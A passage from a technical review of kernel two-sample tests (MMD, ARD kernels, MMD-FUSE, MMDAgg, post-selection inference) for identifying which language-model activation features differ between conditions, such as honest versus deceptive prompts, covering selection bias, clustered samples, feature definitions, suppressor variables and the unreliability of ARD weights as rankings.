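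With 500 shuffles, however, a deep kernel must be trained 501 times, which is why Liu and colleagues split the data instead. ARD kernels take less computation to fit, and fewer shuffles may be enough. Schrab notes that his power guarantees require only 192 shuffles at a 5 per cent level and 95 per cent power, and that other work used 39. Both figures are for tests that do not refit the kernel. With 39 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/40, or 0.025, which is low enough for one overall test but not for much more.

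Refitting the kernel on every shuffle avoids splitting the data, but it can also lose the power gained by doing so. Biggs and colleagues warn that a very flexible kernel may memorise the sample under every labelling, so that the shuffled statistics are as large as the original one. This is likely with activations, because a linear classifier with 4,000 features and 400 samples can separate almost any assignment of labels perfectly. If the statistic is training accuracy, it is 100 per cent on every shuffle and the p-value is 1, even when the conditions differ. Refitting needs a restricted kernel or strong regularisation (a penalty on complicated fits) to have any power.

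### Learning without a split

Researchers can also fit a kernel to the data without using the labels. Biggs and colleagues show that a researcher may use the whole data set to choose any setting that depends only on the pooled samples. Shuffling the labels leaves the pool unchanged, so the setting is the same for every shuffle and the test keeps its level. Such settings include the median heuristic, a sparse autoencoder trained on the pooled activations, and a rule that drops features that are almost never active in either condition. A rule that keeps the features with the largest difference between conditions does not qualify, because it uses the labels. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, a paper from October 2026, lists a related option, which is to learn the representation from auxiliary data.

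Kübler and colleagues use the labels and correct the threshold instead of splitting the data. Their method belongs to post-selection inference, also called selective inference, which computes p-values that account for using the same data to choose and test a hypothesis. The researcher fixes a few kernels in advance and computes a simplified MMD estimate for each by dividing the samples into separate groups of four, two from each condition, and averaging the results over the groups. This estimate is noisy, but unlike the full estimate, it follows a normal distribution in large samples even when the conditions do not differ.

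The method then finds the weighted combination of kernels with the highest signal-to-noise ratio and counts the kernels that contribute to it. The threshold rises with that count, to 2.45 for two kernels and 3.55 for six, instead of 1.645. If only one kernel contributes, the threshold comes from a truncated normal distribution. In 5,000 trials per setting, on three data sets and with up to six kernels, this test had at least as much power as splitting the data in any proportion.

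But in that comparison, the splitting tests used the same noisy estimate. Biggs and colleagues say the method has low power in practice, where a splitting test can use the full estimate. The method's level is also only approximately correct, and only for large samples. Kübler and colleagues leave open whether the approach extends to kernels that are not combinations of a fixed set, so for now it can't be used with ARD weights or deep kernels.

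MMDAgg runs a test with each of several kernels on all the data and rejects if any of the tests rejects. The thresholds must therefore be stricter than usual to keep the overall false-alarm rate at 5 per cent. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5 per cent by the number of kernels, so each of ten kernels gets 0.5 per cent. This is too strict when the kernels are similar, because their tests tend to give false alarms together. MMDAgg instead uses a second round of shuffles to find the most lenient thresholds that keep the overall rate at 5 per cent. *MMD Aggregated Two-Sample Test*, which introduced the method, proves that the overall rate stays within 5 per cent in small samples too.

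MMD-FUSE merges the kernels into a single statistic. For $r$ kernels with equal prior weight, it is

$$\mathrm{FUSE}=\frac{1}{\lambda}\log\left(\frac{1}{r}\sum_{k}\exp\left(\lambda\,\frac{\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}_k^2}{\sqrt{N_k}}\right)\right)$$

Here $N_k$ is the sum of the squared similarities over all ordered pairs of different points in the pooled data, divided by $n(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of samples in the first condition. With equal sample sizes, $N_k$ is about four times the average squared similarity. Dividing by $\sqrt{N_k}$ puts the kernels on a common scale. The formula is a soft maximum, so the largest value counts most but others close to it also contribute. The result is at most $\log(r)/\lambda$ below the true maximum, and Biggs and colleagues set $\lambda$ to almost exactly the number of samples per condition. With ten kernels and 100 samples, the gap is at most 0.023.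 Because there is only one statistic, one ordinary permutation test is enough, and it keeps its level at any sample size.

Biggs and colleagues compared these tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, with 2,021 images per condition. MMD-FUSE had a power of 0.94 and MMDAgg 0.88. The deep kernel, which had to train on about half of the images, had a power of 0.74. A Gaussian kernel with the median heuristic, which needs no split, reached 0.68. On photographs of galaxies, the deep kernel did better than both combined tests as the samples grew, so splitting can give higher power when data are plentiful.

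MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg are good defaults for a researcher who only wants to know whether activations differ between two conditions. In their standard form, they don't help locate the features that differ, because their Gaussian and Laplace kernels apply one lengthscale to all features.

### A valid test certifies no single feature

A researcher could avoid all these errors, fit an ARD kernel on half the data and get a tiny p-value on the other half. The test's null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical. Rejecting it means concluding that they differ somewhere, but the kernel's largest weights may still belong to features that do not differ.

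Suppose the kernel gives equal weight to ten features, one with a real shift of one standard deviation and nine that differed in the training half only by chance. With 50 test samples per condition, the real shift adds 1 to the sum of squared differences between means, while chance variation in that sum has a standard deviation of about 0.18. The test will almost certainly reject because of the one real shift, even though the other nine features were included by chance. The test half checks only the kernel as a whole, so the rejection doesn't confirm that each feature differs between conditions.

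When there are many features to choose from, some will show large differences by chance. Suppose 1,000 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, do not differ between conditions, and there are 100 samples per condition. The difference between two sample means then has a standard error of 0.14, as in the earlier calculation, and about 50 features will be significant at the 5 per cent level. The largest difference will typically be about 0.48 standard deviations, with an uncorrected p-value below 0.001, even though the expected difference for that feature on new data is zero.

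Jiang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features. With that many features, the largest difference arising by chance would be about 0.62 under the same assumptions. The exact figure would be different because sparse-autoencoder features are mostly zero and far from normally distributed.

Selection also exaggerates real differences. A feature with a true shift of 0.3 can beat the best of the 1,000 chance features only when its apparent shift exceeds about 0.48, so whenever it ranks first, its apparent shift is too large by roughly 60 per cent or more. The effect will look weaker in a second sample even though the model has not changed.

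### Testing the features that the data chose

Post-selection inference can also give each selected feature a p-value. *Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator* (Yamada, Wu and colleagues, 2018) develops a method that computes the MMD of each feature separately and selects the $k$ features with the highest scores. It then tests the null hypothesis that each selected feature has the same distribution in both conditions, using a p-value that is conditional on the data having selected that set.

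Selecting the top $k$ of $d$ features means that every selected score is at least as high as every score left out. This condition amounts to $k(d-k)$ linear inequalities, which together define a polyhedron. If the scores are jointly normal, an earlier result called the polyhedral lemma shows that each score, given the selection, follows a normal distribution cut off at limits the researcher can compute from the data.

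The cut-off matters most for features that were only just selected. Suppose the scores are independent, with a standard error of 1, and the best feature left out scored 3.2. Every selected feature must then have scored at least 3.2. If one scored 3.4, its usual p-value is 0.0003. The corrected p-value is the chance of scoring above 3.4 given a score above 3.2, which is 0.49. A score of 5 still gives a corrected p-value of 0.0004.

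The lemma requires normally distributed scores, but the full MMD estimate is not normally distributed when a feature has the same distribution in both conditions. Yamada and colleagues therefore average over randomly selected pairs, typically ten times as many pairs as samples. Using fewer pairs makes the estimate noisier, and using many more makes it non-normal again.

They tested the method on 50 independent features, ten of which differed in mean or variance. In each of 200 runs, they selected the top 30 features and tested each at the 5 per cent level. The false-positive rate stayed close to 5 per cent with the corrected tests but was higher with uncorrected ones. They also added random features to four small real data sets, bringing each from between 7 and 11 features to 100. The method detected between 53 and 74 per cent of the original features using the random-pairs estimate, with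 a false-positive rate of 6 or 7 per cent. It detected only 5 to 15 per cent using the estimate from separate groups of four, which Kübler and colleagues rely on. These detection rates may be somewhat too low, because they assume that every original feature differs, which is not known.

Lim, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection*, argue that this method gives away power by conditioning on too much. To test feature 7, it is enough to condition on the selection of feature 7, whichever other features the data selected with it. That event is too complicated for the polyhedral lemma, so Lim and colleagues approximate its effect with a multiscale bootstrap:

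1. They simulate new sets of scores around the observed ones, as if the sample had been smaller or larger, at ten sizes from half to twice the real one.
2. At each size, they record how often feature 7 is among the top $k$.
3. They fit a line to the transformed frequencies and extrapolate it to estimate how far the observed scores are from the boundary at which feature 7 would drop out.
4. They use this distance to correct the p-value.

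The table compares the two methods on real data with 100 to 138 samples. Each data set has 8 to 13 original features, which count as real, and 30 artificial ones. The figures are averages over 100 trials at the 5 per cent level.

| Data | Detected, Yamada and colleagues | Detected, Lim and colleagues | False positives, Yamada and colleagues | False positives, Lim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
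| Pulsars | 0.746 | 0.993 | 0.063 | 0.056 |
| Heart disease | 0.359 | 0.588 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Wine | 0.567 | 0.749 | 0.054 | 0.057 |

The gain in power is substantial and comes with no increase in false positives. It largely disappears when there are few candidates and few selections. The detection rates cover only real features that reached the top $k$, so a real feature that missed the selection does not count as a failure.

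Both methods test each feature's marginal distribution, which is its distribution ignoring all other features. If two conditions differ only in how two features vary together, each feature has the same marginal distribution in both conditions, so neither method can find those features except by a false alarm. If a feature differs only because it depends on another feature that differs, both methods will correctly report that it differs.

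Neither method can produce p-values for features chosen by their ARD weights. Those weights come from many steps of numerical optimisation on all features at once, and no simple set of inequalities describes which features get the largest weights.

### Splitting and false discoveries

Plain splitting uses one half of the data to select features, by ARD weight or any other rule, and the other half to test each selected feature with an ordinary permutation test. The p-values need no correction for how the features were selected, don't assume a normal distribution, and are valid for small samples. The test half must not be used in any choice, including the choice of sparsity penalty, which controls how many features a method keeps.

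A correction for the number of tests is still necessary, both here and after post-selection inference. In the experiment with 50 features, at least 20 of the 30 selected features did not differ, so a 5 per cent false-positive rate gives about one false feature per run, alongside at most ten real ones. That may be acceptable, but suppose a researcher selects the top 1,000 of 65,536 features and only ten really differ. The same rate then gives about 50 false features and at most ten real ones, so more than four in five of the significant features would be false positives.

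Researchers usually deal with this by controlling the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported features. The standard procedure, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 30 features and a target of 10 per cent, it compares the smallest with 0.1 × 1/30, or 0.0033, the next with 0.1 × 2/30, and so on. It finds the last p-value within its limit and reports that feature and all those before it. This keeps the false-discovery rate at or below the target if the p-values are independent or positively dependent in a particular sense, and a stricter version works under any dependence. For a feature to be reported alone, its p-value must be at most 0.0033, so the permutation test needs at least 299 shuffles.

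Splitting gives up half the data, while post-selection inference uses all of it but loses some of the information and relies on a noisier estimate. Yamada and colleagues compared their method with uncorrected tests, and Lim and colleagues compared theirs with Yamada's, so we can't tell from their experiments whether splitting or post-selection inference finds more real features. For activations, splitting has the practical advantage of placing no restrictions on how the features were found.

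A researcher who is content with differences in means can avoid both. The researcher shuffles the labels, recomputes all 1,000 differences, records the largest, and repeats. In the example above, the largest difference stays below about 0.57 standard deviations in 95 per cent of shuffles. Any feature that exceeds this value in the real data differs by more than the search would usually produce by chance. This standard is strict because it limits the chance of reporting even one false feature.

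### Completions of the same prompt

All these guarantees assume interchangeable samples, which completions of the same prompt are not.

Suppose each condition has 25 prompts of its own and 20 completions for each prompt, and the values of a feature in two completions of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3. For estimating the feature's mean, the 500 completions are worth only

$$\frac{500}{1+(20-1)\times 0.3}=\frac{500}{6.7}\approx 75$$

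independent samples. A test that treats all 500 as independent underestimates the standard error by a factor of $\sqrt{6.7}$, or 2.6. If the conditions do not differ, a test at the 5 per cent level will then give a false alarm about 45 per cent of the time. More completions hardly help: even an unlimited number from these 25 prompts would be worth only 25/0.3, or 83, independent samples. Drawing one completion from each of 500 prompts would give the full 500.

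When each prompt belongs to one condition, the remedy is again to shuffle whole prompts. If the experiment runs every prompt in both conditions, the shuffle can instead swap the two groups of completions within a prompt. With 25 prompts, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, ways to choose which prompts to swap. Running every prompt in both conditions is better where possible, because both conditions then cover the same topics.

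A split must also keep all of a prompt's completions in the same half, or the training and test halves will not be independent. Suppose three of the deceptive prompts concern tax and none of the honest ones do. The fitted kernel may give a large weight to a feature that responds to tax. If the same prompts appear in the test half, the feature will separate the conditions there too, and the p-value will be small even if deception has no effect on the activations. Splitting by prompt can expose such a feature, because the deceptive prompts in the test half may have nothing to do with tax. Paraphrases of a prompt should go in the same half as the original.

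The number of prompts also limits what a test of single features can show. With five prompts per condition in the test half, there are 252 ways to assign the labels. The test counts differences in means in either direction, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. A single real feature among 30 candidates needs a p-value of 0.0033 or less, which it could never reach, however many completions the researcher draws.

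The methods of Yamada and Lim and their colleagues also assume independent samples. On clustered data they would underestimate the noise in each feature's score, so their p-values would be too small. Averaging the completions of each prompt into one vector avoids this, but it discards any difference in how much the completions vary.

### Searching over layers and token positions

A study of activations usually covers several places in the model. Testing 40 layers at five token positions gives 200 sets of activations, and about ten will be significant at the 5 per cent level even if nothing differs. Reporting only the best layer is therefore a form of selection, like reporting only the best kernel.

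The Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of 0.00025 from each test, and therefore at least 3,999 shuffles. It is also too strict, because neighbouring layers have similar activations and tend to give false alarms together. A better method applies each shuffle to all 200 sets, puts the statistics on a common scale and records the largest. The largest original statistic must then exceed the largest statistics from the shuffles. MMD-FUSE and MMDAgg can do much the same if each of their kernels uses only one layer. Alternatively, the researcher can use the training half to choose a layer, then test only that layer on the other half.

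A correction accounts only for the tests that the researcher counts. If a researcher tries three ways of pooling tokens, two sparse autoencoders and several wordings of the deceptive instruction before settling on an analysis, they have in effect run far more than 200 tests. Few people keep a record of such choices, so it is safer to set some prompts aside at the start and use them only once the analysis is final.

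## Which features count as the ones that separate two conditions?

"The features that differ" has several definitions, and a method that is right under one definition can be wrong under another. A researcher can therefore correct for every kind of selection and still not know what the resulting list of features means. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) argue in *Null importance* that no definition is universally correct, because each answers a different scientific question. They point out that a result can be stable across analyses and still concern the wrong kind of relevance in all of them.

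### Four definitions

P and Q are again the distributions of the whole feature vector in the two conditions. Under the simplest definition, the marginal one, a feature counts if its own distribution differs between P and Q. The post-selection methods of Yamada and Lim and their colleagues use this definition.

Hara, Katsuki and colleagues (2017), in *Consistent Nonparametric Different-Feature Selection via the Sparsest k-Subgraph Problem*, define a whole set of features at once. If we leave out the set $S$, the remaining features must have the same joint distribution in both conditions. If we then return any single member of $S$, the distributions must differ again:

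$$P_{S^c}=Q_{S^c},\qquad P_{S^c\cup\{d\}}\neq Q_{S^c\cup\{d\}}\ \text{ for every } d\in S$$

Here $S^c$ is the set of features outside $S$, and a subscript restricts a distribution to the features named. A set $S$ that meets both requirements is minimal in the sense that every feature in it is needed. Hara and colleagues assume that only one such set exists, and regard the problem as ill-posed otherwise.

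Mitsuzawa and colleagues start from the features that a researcher can safely discard. A group of features is redundant if its joint distribution is the same in both conditions and if, within each condition, it is independent of all the other features. Removing the largest redundant group $U$ leaves the discriminating set $S$, so that

$$P=P_S\otimes P_U,\qquad Q=Q_S\otimes P_U$$

where $\otimes$ joins independent parts. The whole difference between the conditions is then a difference between $P_S$ and $Q_S$.

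Every pair of distributions has exactly one discriminating set. The formal definition requires that $S$ contain no redundant group and that no larger set containing $S$ have this property. Suppose that $S_1$ and $S_2$ both meet these requirements. If their union contained a redundant group, part of that group would lie in one of the two sets, say $S_1$. That part would have the same distribution in both conditions and would be independent of the rest of $S_1$, so $S_1$ would contain a redundant group, a contradiction. The union therefore has no redundant group. Since no larger set may have this property, $S_1$ and $S_2$ must both equal the union, and hence each other.

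By the conditional definition, a feature counts if it still carries information about the condition once we know all the other features. Equivalently, its distribution given the others differs between the conditions. *Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2021) uses this definition to look for compromised sensors in a network. An attacker who replays a sensor's readings from the day before preserves their distribution but breaks their relationship to the readings of nearby sensors.

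### Three cases with two features

The definitions already disagree when there are only two features, both normally distributed:

- Only the correlation differs. Each feature has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both conditions, but their correlation is 0 in P and 0.8 in Q.
- Feature 1 shifts and feature 2 is correlated with it. The mean of feature 1 is higher by 1 in Q, while feature 2 has the same distribution in both conditions. Their correlation is 0.8 throughout, and both standard deviations are 1.
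- Feature 1 shifts and feature 2 is a noisy copy. Feature 1 shifts as before, and feature 2 equals feature 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

| Definition | Only the correlation differs | Feature 2 is correlated with feature 1 | Feature 2 is a noisy copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Neither | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Minimal set | 1 or 2, but not both | 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Discriminating set | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 |
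| Conditional | 1 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 |

No two rows are the same. When only the correlation differs, the minimal set is ambiguous, as Mitsuzawa and colleagues point out, because leaving out either feature leaves the other with the same distribution in P and Q. {1} and {2} are therefore both minimal sets, but {1, 2} is not. Minimal sets can also differ greatly in size. Suppose that ten features are independent in P, and that in Q feature 1 has a correlation of 0.3 with each of the other nine, which stay independent of one another. Then feature 1 alone is a minimal set, and so is the set of the other nine.

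When the correlation between two features changes, the data cannot show which feature is responsible. *Adversarial Learning for Feature Shift Detection and Correction* (2023) considers manipulations where the altered features look normal when examined without the unaltered ones, and vice versa. Any selection of features that carries information about the difference must then include some unaltered ones.

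The conditional definition leaves out the noisy copy, even though the copy shifts just as much as feature 1. A classifier using only feature 1 labels 69 per cent of samples correctly and one using only the copy labels 67 per cent, but adding the copy to feature 1 does not improve accuracy. If the copy were exact, neither feature would count, because each would make the other redundant. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that conditional importance in prediction can also be zero when other variables contain the same information.

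Such disagreements also arise with ordinary data. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict daily bicycle rentals from features such as temperature, season and humidity. They scored each feature's importance in two standard ways, by shuffling its values and measuring the loss of accuracy, and by retraining the model without it. The two scores ranked the leading features differently. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can reveal more than one type of association.

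The discriminating set contains every feature that any other definition picks out, both in these three cases and in general. A feature outside it belongs to a group that has the same distribution in both conditions and is independent of all other features. Such a feature cannot differ on its own, and it cannot add information about the condition. Adding it back to a set of features whose distribution matches across conditions also cannot create a difference. However, the discriminating set may also contain many features that a researcher would not want.

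### A large weight on a feature that does not shift

The middle case deserves a closer look, because it shows how a good classifier can give a large weight to a feature with no difference of its own. For two normal distributions with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$ and a difference in means $\delta$, the best linear separator has weights proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. With a correlation of 0.8 and a shift of 1 in feature 1, this gives

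$$w\propto\begin{pmatrix}1&0.8\\0.8&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.8\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights on features 1 and 2 are in the ratio 1 to −0.8, although feature 2 alone classifies no better than chance. Feature 2 helps because it shares variation with feature 1. Subtracting 0.8 times feature 2 from feature 1 removes that variation, which reduces the standard deviation from 1 to 0.6 and leaves the shift of 1 unchanged. Accuracy therefore rises from 69 to 80 per cent.

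Statisticians call feature 2 a suppressor variable. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. A model that predicts the disease may still use age to adjust the blood pressure reading, because normal blood pressure depends on age. In a language model, one feature might respond to both deception and answer length, and another only to length. A probe for deception would use the length feature to correct the first one, so a researcher would be wrong to call the length feature a deception feature because the probe uses it.

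*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the weights for any correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$. The ratio of the shifting feature's weight to the suppressor's is 1 to $-c\,s_1/s_2$, so a suppressor with a small standard deviation can get a larger weight than the feature that shifts. In an example from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013), a measurement channel with no difference between the conditions gets twice the weight of the one that differs.

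That paper's remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the data. The resulting pattern shows how strongly each feature reflects the classifier's output. In the middle case, the pattern is proportional to (1, 0), so the suppressor's entry is zero. In the noisy-copy case, the weights are proportional to (1, 0) and the pattern to (1, 1), because both features shift by the same amount. For this kind of separator, the weights follow the conditional definition and the pattern follows the differences in means, so neither is a more accurate version of the other.

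Wilming and colleagues show that several popular explanation methods, including permutation importance, assign importance to suppressors. They count this as an error because they require an important feature to be statistically associated with the target, which amounts to the marginal definition. The same suppressor is a correct answer under the conditional definition, or as a member of the discriminating set.

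### When the discriminating set is everything

Of the four definitions, only the discriminating set always gives exactly one answer and captures every difference. It works well on synthetic data, where a researcher can make the irrelevant features independent of the rest, but it may not work as well on activations. The following is an inference from the definition, not a result that Mitsuzawa and colleagues state.

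A group of features can be redundant only if it is independent of all the others. If no group of coordinates in a hidden state is independent of the rest, the discriminating set is the whole vector whenever the conditions differ at all. This can happen even if some pairs of coordinates are independent. Suppose that 4,000 features form a chain in which each has a correlation of 0.8 with the next and depends on the others only through its neighbours, and that only feature 1 shifts between conditions. The marginal definition selects only feature 1, which is also the only minimal set. The conditional definition adds feature 2, which acts as a suppressor, and the discriminating set contains all 4,000 features.

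Exact independence is unlikely in a neural network because its coordinates all depend on the same text. Sparse-autoencoder features are not independent either. Jiang and colleagues found that features for offensive language tended to occur in the same internet comments as features for race, gender and religion. A researcher could ignore dependence below some threshold to get a smaller set, but the set would then vary with the threshold, and the uniqueness proof would no longer apply.

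### A location needs a basis

All four definitions assume a list of features, which is a choice of axes, or basis. A Gaussian kernel with one lengthscale for all features depends only on the distance between two points. Rotating the axes preserves distances, so the MMD and the p-value stay the same. The choice of basis therefore affects localisation but not detection with this kernel.

Take two independent features with a standard deviation of 1, and let feature 1 shift by 1. All four definitions agree that only feature 1 differs. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees, which gives the new features

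$$u=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

These features are also independent with a standard deviation of 1, but each shifts by 0.71, and both now differ under all four definitions. The data contain the same information as before. With 4,000 such features, a rotation can turn a shift of 0.5 in one coordinate into a shift of 0.008 in each, or the reverse.

An ARD kernel is tied to the axes because it can only stretch or shrink them. In the original basis, a weight of zero on feature 2 makes the kernel depend on $(x_1-y_1)^2$ alone. If $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are the differences between the two points in the new features, the same quantity becomes

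$$(x_1-y_1)^2=\tfrac12\Delta u^2+\tfrac12\Delta v^2+\Delta u\,\Delta v$$

An ARD kernel has no term for the product $\Delta u\,\Delta v$, so no choice of weights on $u$ and $v$ reproduces the original kernel. A sparse set of weights may therefore reflect the chosen axes as much as the difference between the conditions.

Neurons are a natural basis in the sense that the network applies its non-linear function to each one separately, so rotating them would change what the network computes. They are not necessarily meaningful to people, however, and many respond to several unrelated things. The coordinates of a hidden state are a less natural basis, because in many models one could rotate the hidden state and adjust the surrounding weight matrices without changing the output.

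Sparse autoencoders offer coordinates that are easier to interpret, but the coordinates depend on the layer, the training data and the number of features. The autoencoder also reconstructs the hidden state imperfectly, and a difference in the part it misses cannot be traced to any of its features. The labels can introduce further error. In Jiang and colleagues' set-up, a language model writes each label after reading ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that do not. For anyone looking for deception, it also matters that only 61,521 of the 65,536 features had labels, possibly because the supplier, Goodfire, had removed many features related to harmful content.

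Named properties of the text are the easiest features to understand and check. For instance, Jiang and colleagues used a language model as a judge to verify such properties in responses, and reported that Grok-4 clarified ambiguities in the user's question more often than nine other models. However, a list of properties includes only those that a person or a model proposed. It also describes the output, so it cannot locate a difference inside the network.

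### A difference is not yet a cause

None of the four definitions requires a feature to help produce the behaviour. Raskutti and colleagues separately define a feature as causally relevant if setting it to different values changes the distribution of the outcome. Testing this directly requires intervening on the model. Without an intervention, what a researcher can conclude depends on how the conditions arose.

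*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) gives rules for brain recordings that carry over to activations if the same assumptions hold. When the researcher assigns the condition at random before the recording, every feature that differs on its own between conditions is an effect of the condition. If such a feature adds no information about the condition once we know the others, like the noisy copy, it is only an indirect effect. A feature that adds information without differing on its own, like the suppressor, provides context for interpreting the others and is not an effect of the condition. A comparison of evaluation and deployment prompts can use the same random assignment.

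The rules are weaker when the researcher sorts runs by what the model did, for example into honest and deceptive ones. The activations precede the behaviour, so a feature with a marginal difference may be a cause, but a hidden factor may also have produced both the feature and the behaviour. According to Weichwald and colleagues, a feature without a marginal difference is not a cause, but this rule assumes that influences never cancel out exactly. They can cancel out if, for example, a model deceives whenever exactly one of two independent features is active, and each is active half the time. Neither feature then has a marginal difference, yet switching either one on or off would change the behaviour every time.

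Many experiments on deception instead instruct the model to lie. Because the researcher controls the instruction, a marginal difference in a feature shows that the instruction affected it, but the feature may have nothing to do with lying. A feature that only responds to the word "lie" in the prompt would also show a marginal difference.

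## Why do ARD weights mislead as a ranking of features?

An ARD weight is an inverse lengthscale, so it measures how small a gap in a feature is enough to make two points dissimilar. The fitted weight depends on the kind of difference between the conditions, on the other features and on the units at least as much as on the size of the difference. A feature with a weight of 2 therefore does not necessarily differ more between the conditions than one with a weight of 1, or matter more for telling them apart.

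### Equally relevant inputs in regression

ARD is much older than its use in two-sample tests. *Sparsity by Default* (Cai, 2026) traces it to David MacKay, who devised it for neural networks in the early 1990s and used it to win an energy-forecasting contest. It later became the standard way to select inputs in Gaussian-process regression, which predicts a number from several inputs by assuming that similar inputs, as measured by the kernel, have similar outputs. Fitting sets the lengthscales to maximise the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed outputs averaged over all the functions that the kernel allows. An input with no effect on the output gets a very long lengthscale, and so a weight near zero.

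The trouble starts with the inputs that do have an effect. Piironen and Vehtari (2015), in *Projection Predictive Model Selection for Gaussian Processes*, built an output from eight inputs that were equally relevant by design:

$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{8}A_j\sin(\phi_j x_j)+\text{noise}$$

Each input was uniform between −1 and 1. The frequencies $\phi_j$ rose in equal steps from $\pi/10$, which gives an almost straight line over that range, to $\pi$, which gives one full wave. The amplitudes $A_j$ gave every term a variance of 1, so each input accounted for the same share of the output. Piironen and Vehtari fitted an ARD kernel to 300 data points and averaged the weights over 200 simulated data sets. Inputs with a nearly straight effect got far smaller weights than those with a wavy effect.

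Paananen, Piironen and colleagues (2017), in *Variable selection for Gaussian processes via sensitivity analysis*, repeated the test and reported weights close to zero for four of the eight inputs. A researcher who kept only the inputs with substantial weights would have discarded four that mattered as much as the rest. The results were similar when the team added irrelevant inputs.

ARD weights mislead because the lengthscale measures how quickly the output changes direction as an input varies. A straight line never changes direction, however steep it is, so it can have a very long lengthscale. Piironen and Vehtari also used the same fitted model to score each input by how much the predictions changed when they left that input out. On average, all eight inputs correctly received the same score, which the lengthscales had failed to show.

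Paananen and colleagues add that the data determine the ratio of the lengthscale to the overall amplitude of the function much better than the lengthscale itself. Two fits can therefore make nearly identical predictions with different weights. Cai expects the order of the weights to be more stable than their values, but shows that the order can also become unreliable as irrelevant inputs are added. With 150 data points and up to 40 inputs, of which three were relevant, the weights of the two strongest relevant inputs stayed well above those of the irrelevant ones. The weight of the weakest relevant input fell towards them as the number of irrelevant inputs grew.

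The survey concludes that ARD is a good heuristic and an effective screening tool, but that no general theorem shows that thresholding its weights recovers the right inputs. It advises against relying on raw lengthscales to determine which inputs matter.

### What carries over to the MMD

Regression and two-sample tests use the same ARD kernel but optimise different objectives. In regression, the marginal likelihood scores predictions of an output and explicitly penalises flexibility. A two-sample test has no output to predict except the condition label, and neither the MMD nor the power criterion $J$ includes that penalty. The regression experiments therefore don't prove anything about MMD weights, but they do show that automatic relevance determination, despite its name, isn't guaranteed to determine relevance.

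The MMD case needs its own calculation, which is derived below from the definition of the MMD and is not a published result. It assumes unlimited data, independent Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1, and small differences between the conditions. It first maximises the squared MMD, because the algebra is simple, and then turns to $J$.

Write $w=1/\ell$ for the ARD weight. If a single feature's mean shifts by $\delta$, the approximation by Reddi and colleagues becomes

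$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\delta^2\,\frac{w^2}{(1+2w^2)^{3/2}}$$

The shift only multiplies the expression, so it doesn't affect where the maximum lies. The best weight is 1 whether the shift is 0.01 or 0.1. Even for a shift of a full standard deviation, the best lengthscale under the exact formula rises only from 1 to 1.04.

If instead the feature's variance changes from 1 to $1+\varepsilon$, then

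$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\frac{3\varepsilon^2}{4}\,\frac{w^4}{(1+2w^2)^{5/2}}$$

The maximum is now at $w=\sqrt2$, a lengthscale of 0.71, and its location again doesn't depend on the size of the change. The same steps work for small changes in higher moments. In each case, the best squared weight equals the order of the lowest moment that changes.

| What changes | Best lengthscale | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
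| Mean | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| Skewness | 0.58 | 1.73 |
| Heaviness of the tails | 0.50 | 2.00 |

When each feature is fitted alone, a change in variance always gets a larger weight than a shift in the mean. For example, at their best weights, a feature whose mean shifts by 0.5 has a squared MMD of 0.047, while one whose variance rises by 10 per cent has a squared MMD of 0.0005. The variance change is about a hundred times smaller on this scale, yet its weight is 41 per cent larger. This resembles the regression result, in that finer structure gets a shorter lengthscale.

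Experiments confirm that the right lengthscale depends on the kind of difference. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (2026) shifted the mean of embeddings from three audio models or rotated them, with the two changes matched in size by a standard measure of distance between distributions. When the median heuristic set the lengthscale, the test detected the shift in all 20 draws for every model, but it detected the rotation in only one, four and none of the 20 draws for the three models.

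### Features compete for weight

With several independent features whose means shift, the squared MMD is approximately

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2\approx\left(\prod_d\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+2w_d^2}}\right)\sum_d\frac{w_d^2\,\delta_d^2}{1+2w_d^2}$$

Raising a feature's weight increases its term in the sum but shrinks the product, which multiplies every term. A feature therefore gets a positive weight only if it contributes more than it costs the others. If $K$ features end up with positive weights, the maximum is at

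$$w_d^2=\frac{K+2}{2}\cdot\frac{\delta_d^2}{\sum_e\delta_e^2}-\frac12$$

where the sum runs over those $K$ features. Their squared weights always add up to 1. If the formula gives a negative number for the weakest feature, that feature's weight is zero and the others share the total.

With two features, the weaker one gets a weight of zero when its shift is less than $1/\sqrt3$ (about 58 per cent) of the stronger one's. Above that point, the weights still exaggerate the difference between the shifts. For example, if the squared shifts are in a ratio of 2 to 1, the squared weights are 5/6 and 1/6, a ratio of 5 to 1.

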